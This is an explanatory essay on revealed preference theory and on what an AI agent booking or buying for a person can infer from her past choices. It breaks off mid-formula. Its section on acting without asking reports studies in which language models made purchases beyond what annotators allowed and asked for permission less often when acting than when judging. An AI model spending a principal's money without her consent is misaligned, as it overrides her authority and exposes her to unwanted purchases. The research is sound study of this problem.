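# Inferring a person's preferences from their choices to justify an AI agent acting for them

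## Choices, preferences and acting for someone else

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. It books travel, orders goods, edits files and sends mail. The person it acts for is called the principal. Principals rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent infers the rest from their past choices. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how to infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference theory, mostly to forecast what people will buy. When an agent spends someone's money based on the same inference, the inference has to justify the purchase as well as forecast what the person would choose.

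Take a simple case. Ana has made five trips on which she could have flown for less money, and each time she took the train. Her AI agent has the record of all five. Now she has to make another trip, one she has not made before, and the agent must book it on its own. Suppose it books the train. To get from the five old tickets to the new one, it has taken three steps:

1. From choices to a ranking. Ana took the train when a cheaper flight was available, so she ranks the train above the flight.
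2. From the ranking to a new case. She ranks the train above the flight on those trips, so she would take it on this one.
3. From a prediction to permission. She would take the train, so the agent may buy the ticket.

Each step can fail while the other two hold. Perhaps the flights in the record had sold out by the time Ana looked. Then five train tickets are no evidence that she ranks trains above flights, however sensibly the agent extends rankings to new trips and however freely she lets it spend. Or the ranking is right and the agent has her leave to book, but the old journeys took three hours and this one takes eleven, and she would fly. Or she would indeed take the train, and the agent has predicted as much, but the only fare left is non-refundable and Ana is still waiting to hear whether her meeting will happen. The agent is right about the train and wrong to buy the ticket. (One could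 reply that it predicted the wrong thing, and should have worked out whether Ana would buy today. That takes care of the meeting. It does not take care of an Ana who simply wants to press the button herself.)

An agent can also have permission to act on a wrong prediction. If Ana tells the agent to book whatever it thinks she would pick, and says she will accept the result, it has her permission to book even when it guesses wrong.

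### What the terms mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". By this definition, "Ana prefers the train to the flight" states a preference, but "Ana likes trains" does not. Everyday English is looser, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four uses of the word. A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one health policy to another judges it better, regardless of what she enjoys. A hiring policy that prefers some applicants gives them a better chance. A waiter who asks a diner whether she would prefer the soup or the salad is just asking which one to bring.

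Hausman argues that economists should use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of options based on every consideration she thinks relevant. Ideally, Ana's agent would know her preferences in this sense, but it has only a list of what she picked. She may enjoy flying more but judge the train better overall, or the other way round.

Choice data record which option a person chose and which others were available. Ana's bank statement shows that she bought five train tickets but not whether she could have flown, so the agent also needs her search results. A choice function *C* takes a menu of options and returns the ones the person would choose from it, so for Ana *C*({train, flight}) = {train}. The simplest rule for inferring preferences from this function counts X as at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some menu that contains Y. It counts X as strictly better if she also never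 chooses Y from a menu that contains X. Whether these comparisons form a coherent ranking depends on consistency conditions that economists call axioms of revealed preference.

A revealed preference is one that somebody attributes to a person based on her choices, as the agent does when it concludes that Ana prefers the train. A stated preference is one that the person reports or writes down as an instruction, such as "trains where possible" in Ana's settings. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, trace the method of "just asking" back to the psychologist Leon Thurstone. In 1931 he proposed asking people to fill in a blank to make two bundles equally attractive, for example by saying how many pairs of shoes they would need with six hats to match eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Leading economists of the day doubted that such answers could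 predict how people would behave in a market. Ben-Akiva and his co-authors still see a trade-off, because asking people can uncover more of what they want than their purchases do, but their answers may not match what they do in the shop. Market researchers often combine the two approaches by having people choose from invented menus of products, such as paper towels that differ in price, sheet count and strength when wet. Ana's agent could do the same with invented trips.

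An ordinal ranking puts options in order without measuring how strongly one is preferred to another. Suppose Ana ranks the train above the flight and the flight above the coach. Any three numbers in the same order represent this ranking equally well, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility is a numerical measure of preference in which the sizes of the differences also have meaning, as they do on a thermometer. Read this way, 3, 2 and 1 put the flight midway between the train and the coach, while 100, 2 and 1 put it almost level with the coach. If Ana chooses the train over the flight five times, her choices are compatible with both. If the train becomes much more expensive, the agent will need to know which is closer to the truth to judge whether she would still choose it.

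### Three things called revealed preference theory

The name "revealed preference theory" covers three positions, which Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, pulls apart.

One is a research programme that Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought unmeasurable, and to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choice alone. He partly succeeded. In 1950 Houthakker showed that a stronger restriction recovers everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. The programme therefore ended up producing methods for constructing utility functions. Economists now use these methods to fit a utility function with adjustable parameters to choices observed from some menus, and then use the function to infer choices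 from menus on which they have no data. An agent that uses Ana's five trips to infer what she would choose for the next one does broadly the same thing, whatever statistical model it uses.

Another position is that only choices count as evidence. An agent that followed it would have to ignore the e-mail in which Ana explains that she cannot work on planes. Beck notes that most philosophers find this position hard to accept because economic models seem to represent people's beliefs as well as their preferences, and what people say about themselves bears on both, as do psychological and neuroscientific findings.

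The boldest position is that "Ana prefers the train" just means that she would choose it in certain circumstances where the flight is available, and that there is no further state of mind for the choice to reveal. This is a narrow kind of behaviourism, since its defenders apply it only to "preference" as a technical term in economics. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. If this view were right, the restriction to choice data would look far more reasonable, because choices would be the thing under study.

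Beck rejects the view that a preference is a pattern of choice, and begins with two standard objections. First, inferring what someone prefers from what she chose requires knowing what she believed she was choosing, and a pattern of choice does not include that. Second, a preference that is a pattern of choice cannot explain the choice, because "I took the vegetarian dish because I prefer vegetarian food" would mean only "I took it because I took it". Recent defenders of the view, among them the philosopher Johanna Thoma, reply that economists gain from treating psychology as a black box, since their models can then apply whatever process goes on in people's heads. Beck answers that economists can leave that process unspecified without denying that it exists. Functionalists, for instance, take a preference to be whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, and they do not need to know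 what realises it.

On the behaviourist view, the ranking step takes little inference, because Ana's five train journeys are part of what her preference consists in. But her agent also has to choose for new trips. If the pattern covers only the trips she has made, it has no bearing on a new one. If it also covers choices she would make but hasn't yet made, the agent must still infer something it has not observed. An engineer can use the tools without accepting the behaviourist view or the restriction on evidence, for example by fitting a utility function to Ana's bookings and letting the agent read her e-mail as well.

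### Acting without asking

As long as software only recommends, errors in these inferences do little harm. If a travel site lists the train first, Ana still chooses which option to click. By clicking, she corrects the prediction if it is wrong and authorises the purchase. An agent that buys on its own skips this step, so it needs some other way to have its predictions corrected and its purchases authorised.

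People already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to make purchases. United Airlines has announced a ban on unauthorised third-party agents booking its flights, partly because of "unintended purchases", according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Agents could prevent most of these by asking before every purchase, but that would make them less useful. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter had Google's Gemini agent look for a flight from Washington to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find one, then stopped for the traveller's details and again for approval before buying. The reporter found this slower and harder than booking by hand, and pointed out that an agent that keeps waiting for a human cannot do much in the background. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*,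 argues more generally that systems that work much faster than people may not get immediate and continuous direction. They therefore need to decide well by default, including in situations for which nobody gave them instructions.

Surveys differ on how many people would let an AI spend their money without approval. Mastercard's *travel trendlines 2026* (2026) reports that 33% would allow this for amounts up to $1,000. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 15,000 consumers in 11 countries for the study, according to Case in *Travellers hand wallets to AI*, though Mastercard has a commercial interest in the result. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. Most of those people, then, want help that fits their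 preferences but do not want an agent to act on those preferences unasked.

Shimizu and colleagues represent this gap in their notation by writing φ(*p*, *u*) for how well a product *p* fits a user *u*, and π(*p*, *e*, *u*) for the furthest the agent may appropriately go without asking, given the evidence *e* about the purchase. A high φ does not imply a high π. In their example, an agent finds a discounted wide-toed sneaker that closely suits a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes. Whether the agent may buy it still depends on whether the product information settles her worry about fit, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with her usual limit, and whether the sale really is about to end. Similarly, Ana's five train journeys are evidence about φ but have almost no bearing on whether the agent may commit her to a non-refundable fare.

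To find out when people would let an agent buy for them, the researchers asked fifteen annotators, including two of the researchers themselves, to play the principal and choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" in each case. Sixteen language models went further than the annotators allowed, and made some purchases even after marking the product evidence as missing. The annotators also disagreed with one another, but their individual answers were fairly predictable. After seeing 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple learner predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79.

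Even if an agent can learn from Ana's past answers what she would let it do, as that last result suggests, predicting that she would say yes is not the same as having her consent. The prediction could stand in for her consent if she had told the agent to rely on such predictions, or if there were some other reason why a prediction should be enough. More data about her answers would only make the prediction more accurate. Gabriel traces the difficulty to the distinction between facts and values, since what people do never settles, by itself, what anyone ought to do. He finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have authority over an agent's conduct at all.

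Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its principal's tastes would sometimes have to ask before acting. In *DelegationBench*, a set of 156 test scenarios, Pochampally (2026) distinguishes questions that seek a missing fact, such as which of two files called "final_report.pdf" the principal means, from questions that seek permission, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file, which it may need to ask even when it is missing no facts. Models that make this distinction when they judge a proposed action do not reliably follow it when they act. All ten models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task themselves, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

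*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote standing rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask". When the agent did ask, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Those approvals are choice data, and an agent that learned from them could conclude that its principal does not mind being overruled, even though she had written that she wanted to decide case by case.

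## What consistent choices reveal and what they leave open

Economists have worked longest on the first of the three steps from Ana's old tickets to her next one, the step from choices to a ranking. They mostly study purchases, because prices and a budget show what else a shopper could have bought with the same money. Suppose Ana's agent also orders her coffee and tea. It has a record of each past order, the prices that day and what she spent. An order of (6, 2) means six packets of coffee and two of tea, and prices of (1, 2) mean coffee costs 1 a packet and tea costs 2.

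### From pairs to cycles

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, from 1938, rules out direct reversals. If Ana buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she must not buy y on another day when she could have afforded x. The same rule applies to menus without prices. If she picks the train when the flight is available, she must not pick the flight on another occasion when the train is available.

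Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction. Suppose Ana buys a kilo of fruit each week, at these prices per kilo:

| Week | Apples | Pears | Plums | Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | apples |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | pears |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | plums |

She spends 3 each week. She takes apples over cheaper pears, then pears over cheaper plums, then plums over cheaper apples. She never reverses a pair, because apples are beyond her budget in the week she buys pears, and so on round the table. Her purchases therefore satisfy the weak axiom, yet no ranking can put apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples. Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom (1976), in *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, showed how to generate infinitely many demand functions with this defect. (A demand function gives a shopper's purchase at every combination of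 prices and income.)

Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 closes the gap by ruling out cycles of any length. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) reports that Houthakker also showed that no stronger test of utility maximisation is possible. But he and Samuelson both assumed that an economist could observe the whole demand function, while Ana's agent has only the orders she happened to place.

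The strong axiom is also too strict about ties. If two bundles cost the same and Ana does not care which she gets, she may order one this week and the other next week. The strong axiom counts that as a contradiction, but the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) does not. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out a version in which buying x when y cost no more shows that x is at least as good as y, and buying x when y cost strictly less shows that x is better. GARP forbids a cycle of these comparisons only if at least one of them shows that a bundle is better, not just at least as good.

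If Ana buys x when y is cheaper, we can infer that x is better for her, because she could have bought y and spent the change on something she wanted. This inference assumes what economists call local non-satiation, which means that however good a bundle is, a slightly different one would be better. Some such assumption is needed because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, anyone can explain any set of purchases by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all bundles. Likewise, Ana's five train tickets are informative because the flights were cheaper, and someone who did not care how she travelled would have flown and kept the difference.

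The assumption is less reliable when goods come only in whole units, because the money left over from a cheaper purchase may not be enough to buy anything. A rational shopper can then violate GARP. This problem goes away if she can spend the leftover money on at least one good that comes in any quantity, even one the agent doesn't observe. Ana spends her leftover money on other things, so the problem probably doesn't affect her coffee orders.

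### Two orders of coffee and tea

In one week the prices are (1, 2) and Ana orders (6, 2). In another they are (2, 1) and she orders (2, 6). She spends 10 both times. To see what her orders reveal, the agent works out what each bundle would have cost in each week:

| Bundle (coffee, tea) | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | **10, bought** | 14 |
| (2, 6) | 14 | **10, bought** |
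| (4, 3) | 10 | 11 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |

Ana ordered (6, 2) one week and (2, 6) another, and each week she could not have afforded the other bundle. Her orders are therefore consistent, but they do not show how she ranks the two bundles. She may love coffee and have switched to tea only because coffee doubled in price, or she may just as well love tea.

If she swaps the purchases, she orders (2, 6) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each order costs her 14, and each time the other bundle would have cost only 10. The first order implies that she prefers (2, 6) to (6, 2), and the second implies the reverse, so no ranking fits both. Real shoppers sometimes buy like this, by mistake or because their tastes have changed.

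The agent can rank some pairs from the original orders. At prices (1, 2), Ana could have had (4, 3) for the same 10 she spent on (6, 2), so (6, 2) is at least as good. She could have had (3, 3) for 9, so (6, 2) is better than (3, 3). The agent could not have learned either ranking just by assuming Ana likes more of everything, because (4, 3) and (3, 3) both contain more tea than (6, 2).

### Afriat's theorem

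Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of this kind satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalises it, meaning that on every occasion the bundle Ana bought scores at least as high as anything else she could have afforded. If the record violates GARP, the only utility functions that can rationalise it are ones that break the assumption of non-satiation, such as the one that scores every bundle the same. So to find out whether a utility function that satisfies non-satiation rationalises the record, the agent only needs to check for cycles, which a computer can do quickly even for a long record.

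The theorem also gives a recipe for finding such a function. It asks for two numbers for each purchase, a utility *u* and a positive weight λ, that satisfy the following inequality for every pair of purchases s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

xₜ is the bundle that Ana bought on occasion t, and pₜ is the list of prices that day. The product pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the other bundle, xₛ, would have cost her on that occasion, and it is negative if xₛ was cheaper. The weight λₜ is the utility that one more unit of money would have brought her at the time. The right-hand side therefore limits the other bundle's utility, which can exceed that of the bundle she bought by no more than the extra money was worth to her. If the other bundle was cheaper, its utility must be lower.

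Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequality from two familiar ideas. If someone spends her money as well as she can, she gets the same utility from the last unit of money whichever good she spends it on, and λ is that utility. If she also has diminishing returns, each further packet is worth less to her than the one before. Valuing the whole difference between two bundles at the starting rate therefore never understates the gain from switching, so the formula gives an upper bound on that gain.

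For Ana's two orders, each bundle would have cost 4 more than the one she bought, so the inequalities are:

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂

If both weights are 1, any two utilities that differ by at most 4 work. The agent can give (6, 2) a utility of 3 and (2, 6) a utility of 0, or the reverse. If the purchases are swapped, the 4s become minus 4s, so each utility has to be lower than the other, which is impossible for any positive weights.

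From these numbers the agent can build a utility function for every bundle, including ones that Ana has never bought. Each past order sets a ceiling on the utility of any bundle, and the function takes the lowest ceiling. With *c* for packets of coffee and *t* for packets of tea, utilities of 3 and 0 give

U(c, t) = the smaller of c + 2t − 7 and 2c + t − 10,

which scores (6, 2) at 3 and (2, 6) at 0. Utilities of 0 and 3 give

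V(c, t) = the smaller of c + 2t − 10 and 2c + t − 7,

which scores them at 0 and 3. Both functions rise with every extra packet of either good, and under both of them Ana's two orders were the best she could afford. They disagree about which of the orders she would rather have. Nor does a gap of 3 measure how strongly she prefers anything, since the agent could have chosen 2 or 4.

The record constrains these numbers only loosely, as the proof of Afriat's theorem shows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the theorem to inferring what a system is maximising from how it behaves, and proves the hard direction by adding one observation at a time. If we ignore ties, a record without cycles must contain some purchase that cost less, on that day, than any of the other bundles would have. We first find numbers for all the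 other purchases. We then give this one a utility low enough to stay under their ceilings, and raise its λ until its own ceiling is above their utilities. A large enough λ always exists because every other bundle would have cost more that day. So although λ is supposed to represent what money was worth to Ana, any large enough value works in the proof.

### What all the rankings share

The two functions for Ana's orders illustrate a general result. In its discussion of Afriat's theorem, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if a consistent record does not show one purchased bundle to be at least as good as another, then some preference that fits the record puts the other one strictly higher. So if the record shows neither bundle to be at least as good as the other, some fitting preferences favor the first and others favor the second. From the choices alone, the agent may infer only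 what is true in every ranking that fits them. For Ana, it may infer that (6, 2) beats (3, 3), but not how (6, 2) ranks against (2, 6).

One more order may not show the agent whether Ana prefers (6, 2) or (2, 6). Suppose both prices fall to 1 and she spends 8 on (4, 4). Either of the other two bundles would also have cost 8, so (4, 4) is at least as good as each of them, but the agent still cannot rank those two against each other. It could have learned their ranking from this order only if she had bought one of them.

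The agent can infer more about Ana's preferences by assuming more about them. In *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021), Chambers and Echenique ask when every increasing and concave utility function that fits a shopper's purchases ranks one bundle above another. Concavity is the assumption of diminishing returns, and it implies that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. With this assumption, the agent can use Ana's first two orders to compare (4, 4) with (5, 0), though she has bought neither. Both orders are at least as good as (5, 0), which she could have afforded each time, and (6, 2) is strictly better because it has more of both goods. Since (4, 4) is an even mixture of the two orders, it must also be better than (5, 0). Without concavity, the agent couldn't rank the two bundles, because (5, 0) contains more coffee and Ana has never revealed anything about (4,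 4).

By their theorem, all these functions rank x above y exactly when x is a weighted average of bundles that the record places at or above x or y, with at least one bundle compared with y and at least one comparison strict. They describe the comparisons an economist can extract this way as typically very incomplete, even when concavity is assumed.

Concavity is an odd assumption to rely on, because Ana's purchases could never disprove it. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that a shopper who maximises a concave utility function passes exactly the same tests as one who is merely non-satiated. Assuming concavity therefore cannot narrow a forecast of what she will buy at new prices, but it lets the agent rank more bundles that she has never bought, as (4, 4) and (5, 0) show. The assumption is reasonable for coffee and tea, where most people like some variety, but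 much less so for two half-doses of different medicines, or for a holiday split between two cities that each need a week.

An agent that has to order something for Ana could reasonably guess that she is like other people who buy a lot of coffee when it is cheap. Such guesses may well be right more often than not, but they rest partly on other people's purchases, so the agent should not describe the result as what Ana's choices revealed. A learning system that fits one utility function to her orders also relies on more than those orders, though its output doesn't show this. Her orders are consistent with many rankings, and the system returns just one, selected by the form of the function or by the data its developers used to train it.

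### Predicting the next order

An agent often needs only a forecast of what Ana would buy next, not her whole ranking. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast purchases without assuming a formula for utility. Given new prices and a budget, the agent goes through everything Ana could buy and discards any purchase that would contradict her earlier ones, which leaves a range of possible purchases.

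Suppose that coffee and tea each cost 1 per packet and Ana has 8 to spend. Before looking at her record, the agent knows only that she will buy between zero and eight packets of coffee and spend the rest on tea. Her old orders, (6, 2) and (2, 6), would each cost exactly 8 now, so whatever she buys, she will show that she considers it at least as good as either of them.

Buying seven coffees and one tea would contradict her first order, because she spent 10 on (6, 2) when (7, 1) would have cost only 9 at prices (1, 2). The same reasoning rules out more than six coffees, and her second order rules out fewer than two. The agent can predict that she will buy between two and six packets of coffee, but it cannot narrow the range further.

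The range depends heavily on how the new budget compares with the old ones. If Ana has 20 to spend at the same prices, her record rules out nothing. She can now afford far more than either old order, and she could not previously have afforded anything she might buy with 20. If she has only 4 to spend, her record again rules out nothing, because she cannot afford the old orders and so cannot reject them. An agent may therefore have years of consistent purchases to draw on and still be unable to predict how its principal would divide her money after a pay rise or the loss of her job.

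*Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) tightens such ranges by combining revealed preference with estimates of expansion paths, which trace how purchases change with income while prices stay fixed. If the agent knew that Ana would have bought (15, 5) and (5, 15) at the old prices with a bigger budget, it could predict more narrowly that she would order between five and fifteen coffees with 20 to spend. But it has not seen her make those purchases. It would have to estimate them, probably from richer shoppers, and its forecast would depend on the assumption that Ana would behave like them if she had more money.

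### Tests that are too easy to pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of consistency when the choices could hardly have violated it. A single purchase always passes. So does a long series in which Ana's budget grows so fast that she could not have afforded any new order on an earlier budget, because her later choices then cannot contradict her earlier ones.

Economists measure this with the power of the test, which is the probability that somebody choosing at random would fail. Bronars proposed the usual version in 1987, using an imaginary shopper who spends her whole budget by picking a random point on the budget line. In Ana's two weeks, that shopper contradicts herself only if each of her orders was also affordable in the other week. Each order has a one in three chance of this, so the chance for both is one in nine. Eight in nine random shoppers would pass Ana's test, so her consistency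 is very little evidence that she was following a ranking.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a related measure called predictive success, which is the share of real shoppers who pass the test minus the share of random shoppers who would pass. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that real shoppers pass about as often as random ones would. Even if every shopper in a large sample passed Ana's two-week test, its predictive success would be only 0.11.

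Her travel record is better by this standard. If she had tossed a coin between train and flight each time, the chance of making the same choice on all five trips would have been 1 in 16. But she faced the same choice on all five trips. If she had chosen once between train and flight, once between two hotels and once between two restaurants, her choices could not have been inconsistent.

Even when the test has high power, a record of choices may reveal little about a person's preferences. Imagine that on all five trips the train had been faster and more comfortable as well as cheaper. A person picking at random would probably have failed the test, but almost anyone with sensible preferences would have taken the train. The agent would learn that Ana was paying attention, but very little about how she weighs comfort against time or money. To tell plausible rankings apart, the agent needs choices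 on which reasonable people differ.

### When the agent misreads the menu

Ana can apply the same method to her agent and try to infer its ranking from its recommendations. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study this problem for an agent that may misunderstand which options are on the menu. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The agent interprets "economics" too broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal.

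In the model, the agent translates each menu S into an interpreted menu I(S), which may leave out real options or add ones that are not there. It then recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S). Ana sees the recommendation but not I(S). The only restriction, called monotonicity, is that adding options to a menu never removes any from the agent's interpretation.

Under these conditions, recommending the train from a menu of train and flight does not by itself show that the agent ranks the train higher, because it may not have considered the flight. Ana can learn more by watching what happens when a menu grows. Suppose the agent recommends the coach from a small menu, then the train from a larger menu that includes all the same options. It must have considered the coach the first time, and by monotonicity it also did so the second time. It therefore ranks the train above the coach.

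Kops and Tsakas's No Shifted Cycles condition requires that switches of this kind never form a loop. If the agent switches from coach to train when one menu grows, it must not switch from train to coach when another grows, and longer chains of switches must not loop back either. Kops and Tsakas prove that an agent's recommendations satisfy this condition if and only if they fit some ranking combined with some monotone misreading. They also show that Ana can be sure only of the comparisons given by the switches and those that follow from them by transitivity.

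Consistent choices may reveal few of an agent's preferences. Kops and Tsakas give an example with three options in which the user ranks x above y and y above z. The agent's recommendations satisfy No Shifted Cycles but establish only that the agent ranks x above y. The agent could rank z first, last or between them.

Suppose Ana ranks the train first, the coach second and the flight last. Her agent misreads every flight in its search results as a coach. It recommends the train whenever there is one, and the coach when the choice is between a coach and a flight, so whenever she has two or more options it recommends what she would have picked. These recommendations show that the agent ranks the train above the coach, but not where it ranks flights, since it has never recognised one. If it ranks flights first, it will start recommending the option Ana likes least once a software update fixes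 the misreading. Before the update, she could have noticed the error only on a route with nothing but flights, where the agent would have recommended a coach that does not exist.

This is how the agent's recommendations can all fit Ana's preferences while its own ranking differs from hers. But if it recommended her favourite from every possible menu, including menus with a single option, then under monotonicity the two rankings would have to be the same.

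Kops and Tsakas also look for conditions that would let a user recover the agent's full ranking. One is that the agent's interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another only when the first menu contains the second. An agent that meets this condition can still confuse options, but only by swapping their labels consistently, so it could not interpret both flights and coaches as coaches. A user can then recover both its full ranking and its misreading from its recommendations. The agent may still recommend options that are not on the menu, for example if it takes x for y, y for z and z for x.

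Without monotonicity, an agent's recommendations reveal nothing about its ranking, even if it always recommends an option from the menu, because it may have considered only the option it recommended.

All of these results assume that the user has seen a recommendation from every possible menu. Three options make seven menus, but ten make 1,023, and Ana will see only a few of them. With so few, her ranking and the agent's can differ even if the agent reads every menu correctly. If both put the train first, they will agree on every trip for which there is a train, even if they rank coaches and flights differently. Ana could discover that difference only when no train is available.

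## How beliefs, errors and habits blur what a choice shows

Afriat's theorem assumes that Ana knows what she is buying and picks the best of what she can afford. If either assumption is false, an agent can infer the wrong ranking even from a perfectly consistent record.

### Choosing on a false belief

Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would expect her to do it again, and would probably be wrong. If Sam had known what was on the spoon, she would have put it down, even though her tastes would have been the same. Beck takes this case from Thoma to illustrate his objection that a pattern of choice leaves out what the chooser believed. He credits the argument to Rosenberg and Hausman.

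An agent also can't infer Sam's beliefs from her behaviour alone. She might have eaten the spoonful because she likes avocado and misread the jar, or because she likes wasabi and read it correctly. As Beck notes, an observer can derive a person's beliefs from their behaviour only by already knowing their preferences. Ana's tickets are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose she took the train five times because she thought the flights left from an airport two hours out of town, when they actually leave from one nearby. Her tickets then reflect her dislike of distant airports, and an agent that books the train for her repeats her mistake.

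A behaviourist can reply by counting beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. "She prefers avocado to wasabi" would then mean that she chooses avocado when her beliefs about what the jars contain are correct. The philosopher Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to remove. Thoma accepts a little of that psychology, since her proposal requires an economist to know something about the chooser's beliefs, but nothing about motives. The economist describes the options in a way that fits those beliefs, and includes a feature if the choice depends on whether the chooser believes it is present.

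Beck answers that this test collects information about motives under another name. Sam's choice depends on whether she believes the paste is wasabi but not on whether she believes the jar has a blue lid. The obvious explanation is that she cares about the taste but not the lid.

Vredenburgh defends behaviourism against Beck's other objection, that a pattern of choice cannot explain a choice. She appeals to an account of causation on which one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If she had picked tea, she would presumably have picked the toss for tea as well, so her first choice seems to cause her second. Beck replies that a proper intervention would change only the first choice, for instance by diverting her hand so that it lands on the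 tea. She would still want coffee, so she would still pick the toss for coffee.

Vredenburgh and Clarke also say behaviourists can restate such explanations as claims that a person in a certain context makes a certain choice. Beck agrees that contexts affect choices. But in the cases that interest economists, such as explaining why people follow a social norm, the context includes what people expect of one another, so the behaviourist is still relying on beliefs.

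Whichever side is right about what a preference is, an agent needs to know both which tickets Ana bought and what she believed about her options.

### A planner and a reward

People who know all the facts can still choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about someone who might be making any mistake at all. They divide the person into two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation by how well it serves what she wants. A planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, and contains all her reasoning and all her biases. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in each situation, is the planner's output:

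p(R) = π

The observer has to work back from π to p and R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely and can predict everything the person will do.

Even this observer cannot rule out a single reward function. For any R whatever, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. So Ana's train journeys fit all of these accounts of her:

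| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What her agent should book |
|---|---|---|
| To take trains | She picks the best option | The train |
| To avoid trains | She picks the worst option | The flight |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the train regardless | Either |

In the formal version, the first row pairs a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest available reward. The second row reverses the sign of the reward, and its planner takes the lowest. The third row pairs a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that always outputs π.

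New menus could narrow down Ana's ranking when the agent could assume that she chose the best option, but they can't here, because all three accounts predict the same choice from every menu. The agent could also lose a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an agent in this position does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

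Nobody would seriously believe the second or third row, but sensible accounts can conflict just as much. Perhaps Ana dislikes flying, and her agent should respect that. Or perhaps she greatly overestimates the risk of a crash, and would fly if she knew the figures. Her bookings could be identical in both cases.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, and argue that choosing the simplest pair favours implausible accounts of a person's preferences.

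Any planner and reward that fit Ana's behaviour can be turned into a program for that behaviour with very little extra code, because the program only has to run the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each row of the table comes close to that minimum. For example, adding a few lines to a program for Ana's behaviour is enough to write "score 1 for whatever she does" and "take the highest score".

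The true pair is probably much more complex, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes the true pair more complex. In support, they note that people disagree about what is rational and have never found a simple theory of it.

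Their argument about opposites doesn't need that conjecture. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So even if the true account of Ana were very simple, an account on which she wants the opposite of everything would be about as simple. (One can invent a programming language that makes the true pair shortest, but only by building the answer into the language.)

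They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these. One such assumption is that Ana is not trying to make her own journeys worse. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

Evidence about how a person decides can help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. We could tell which if we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from his manner, provided we knew what the steps in her thinking meant. Ana's e-mail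 could give her agent similar evidence, though the agent would have to interpret the e-mail too.

### Treating mistakes as noise

The usual assumption in machine learning is that people choose well but not perfectly. Its most common form is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

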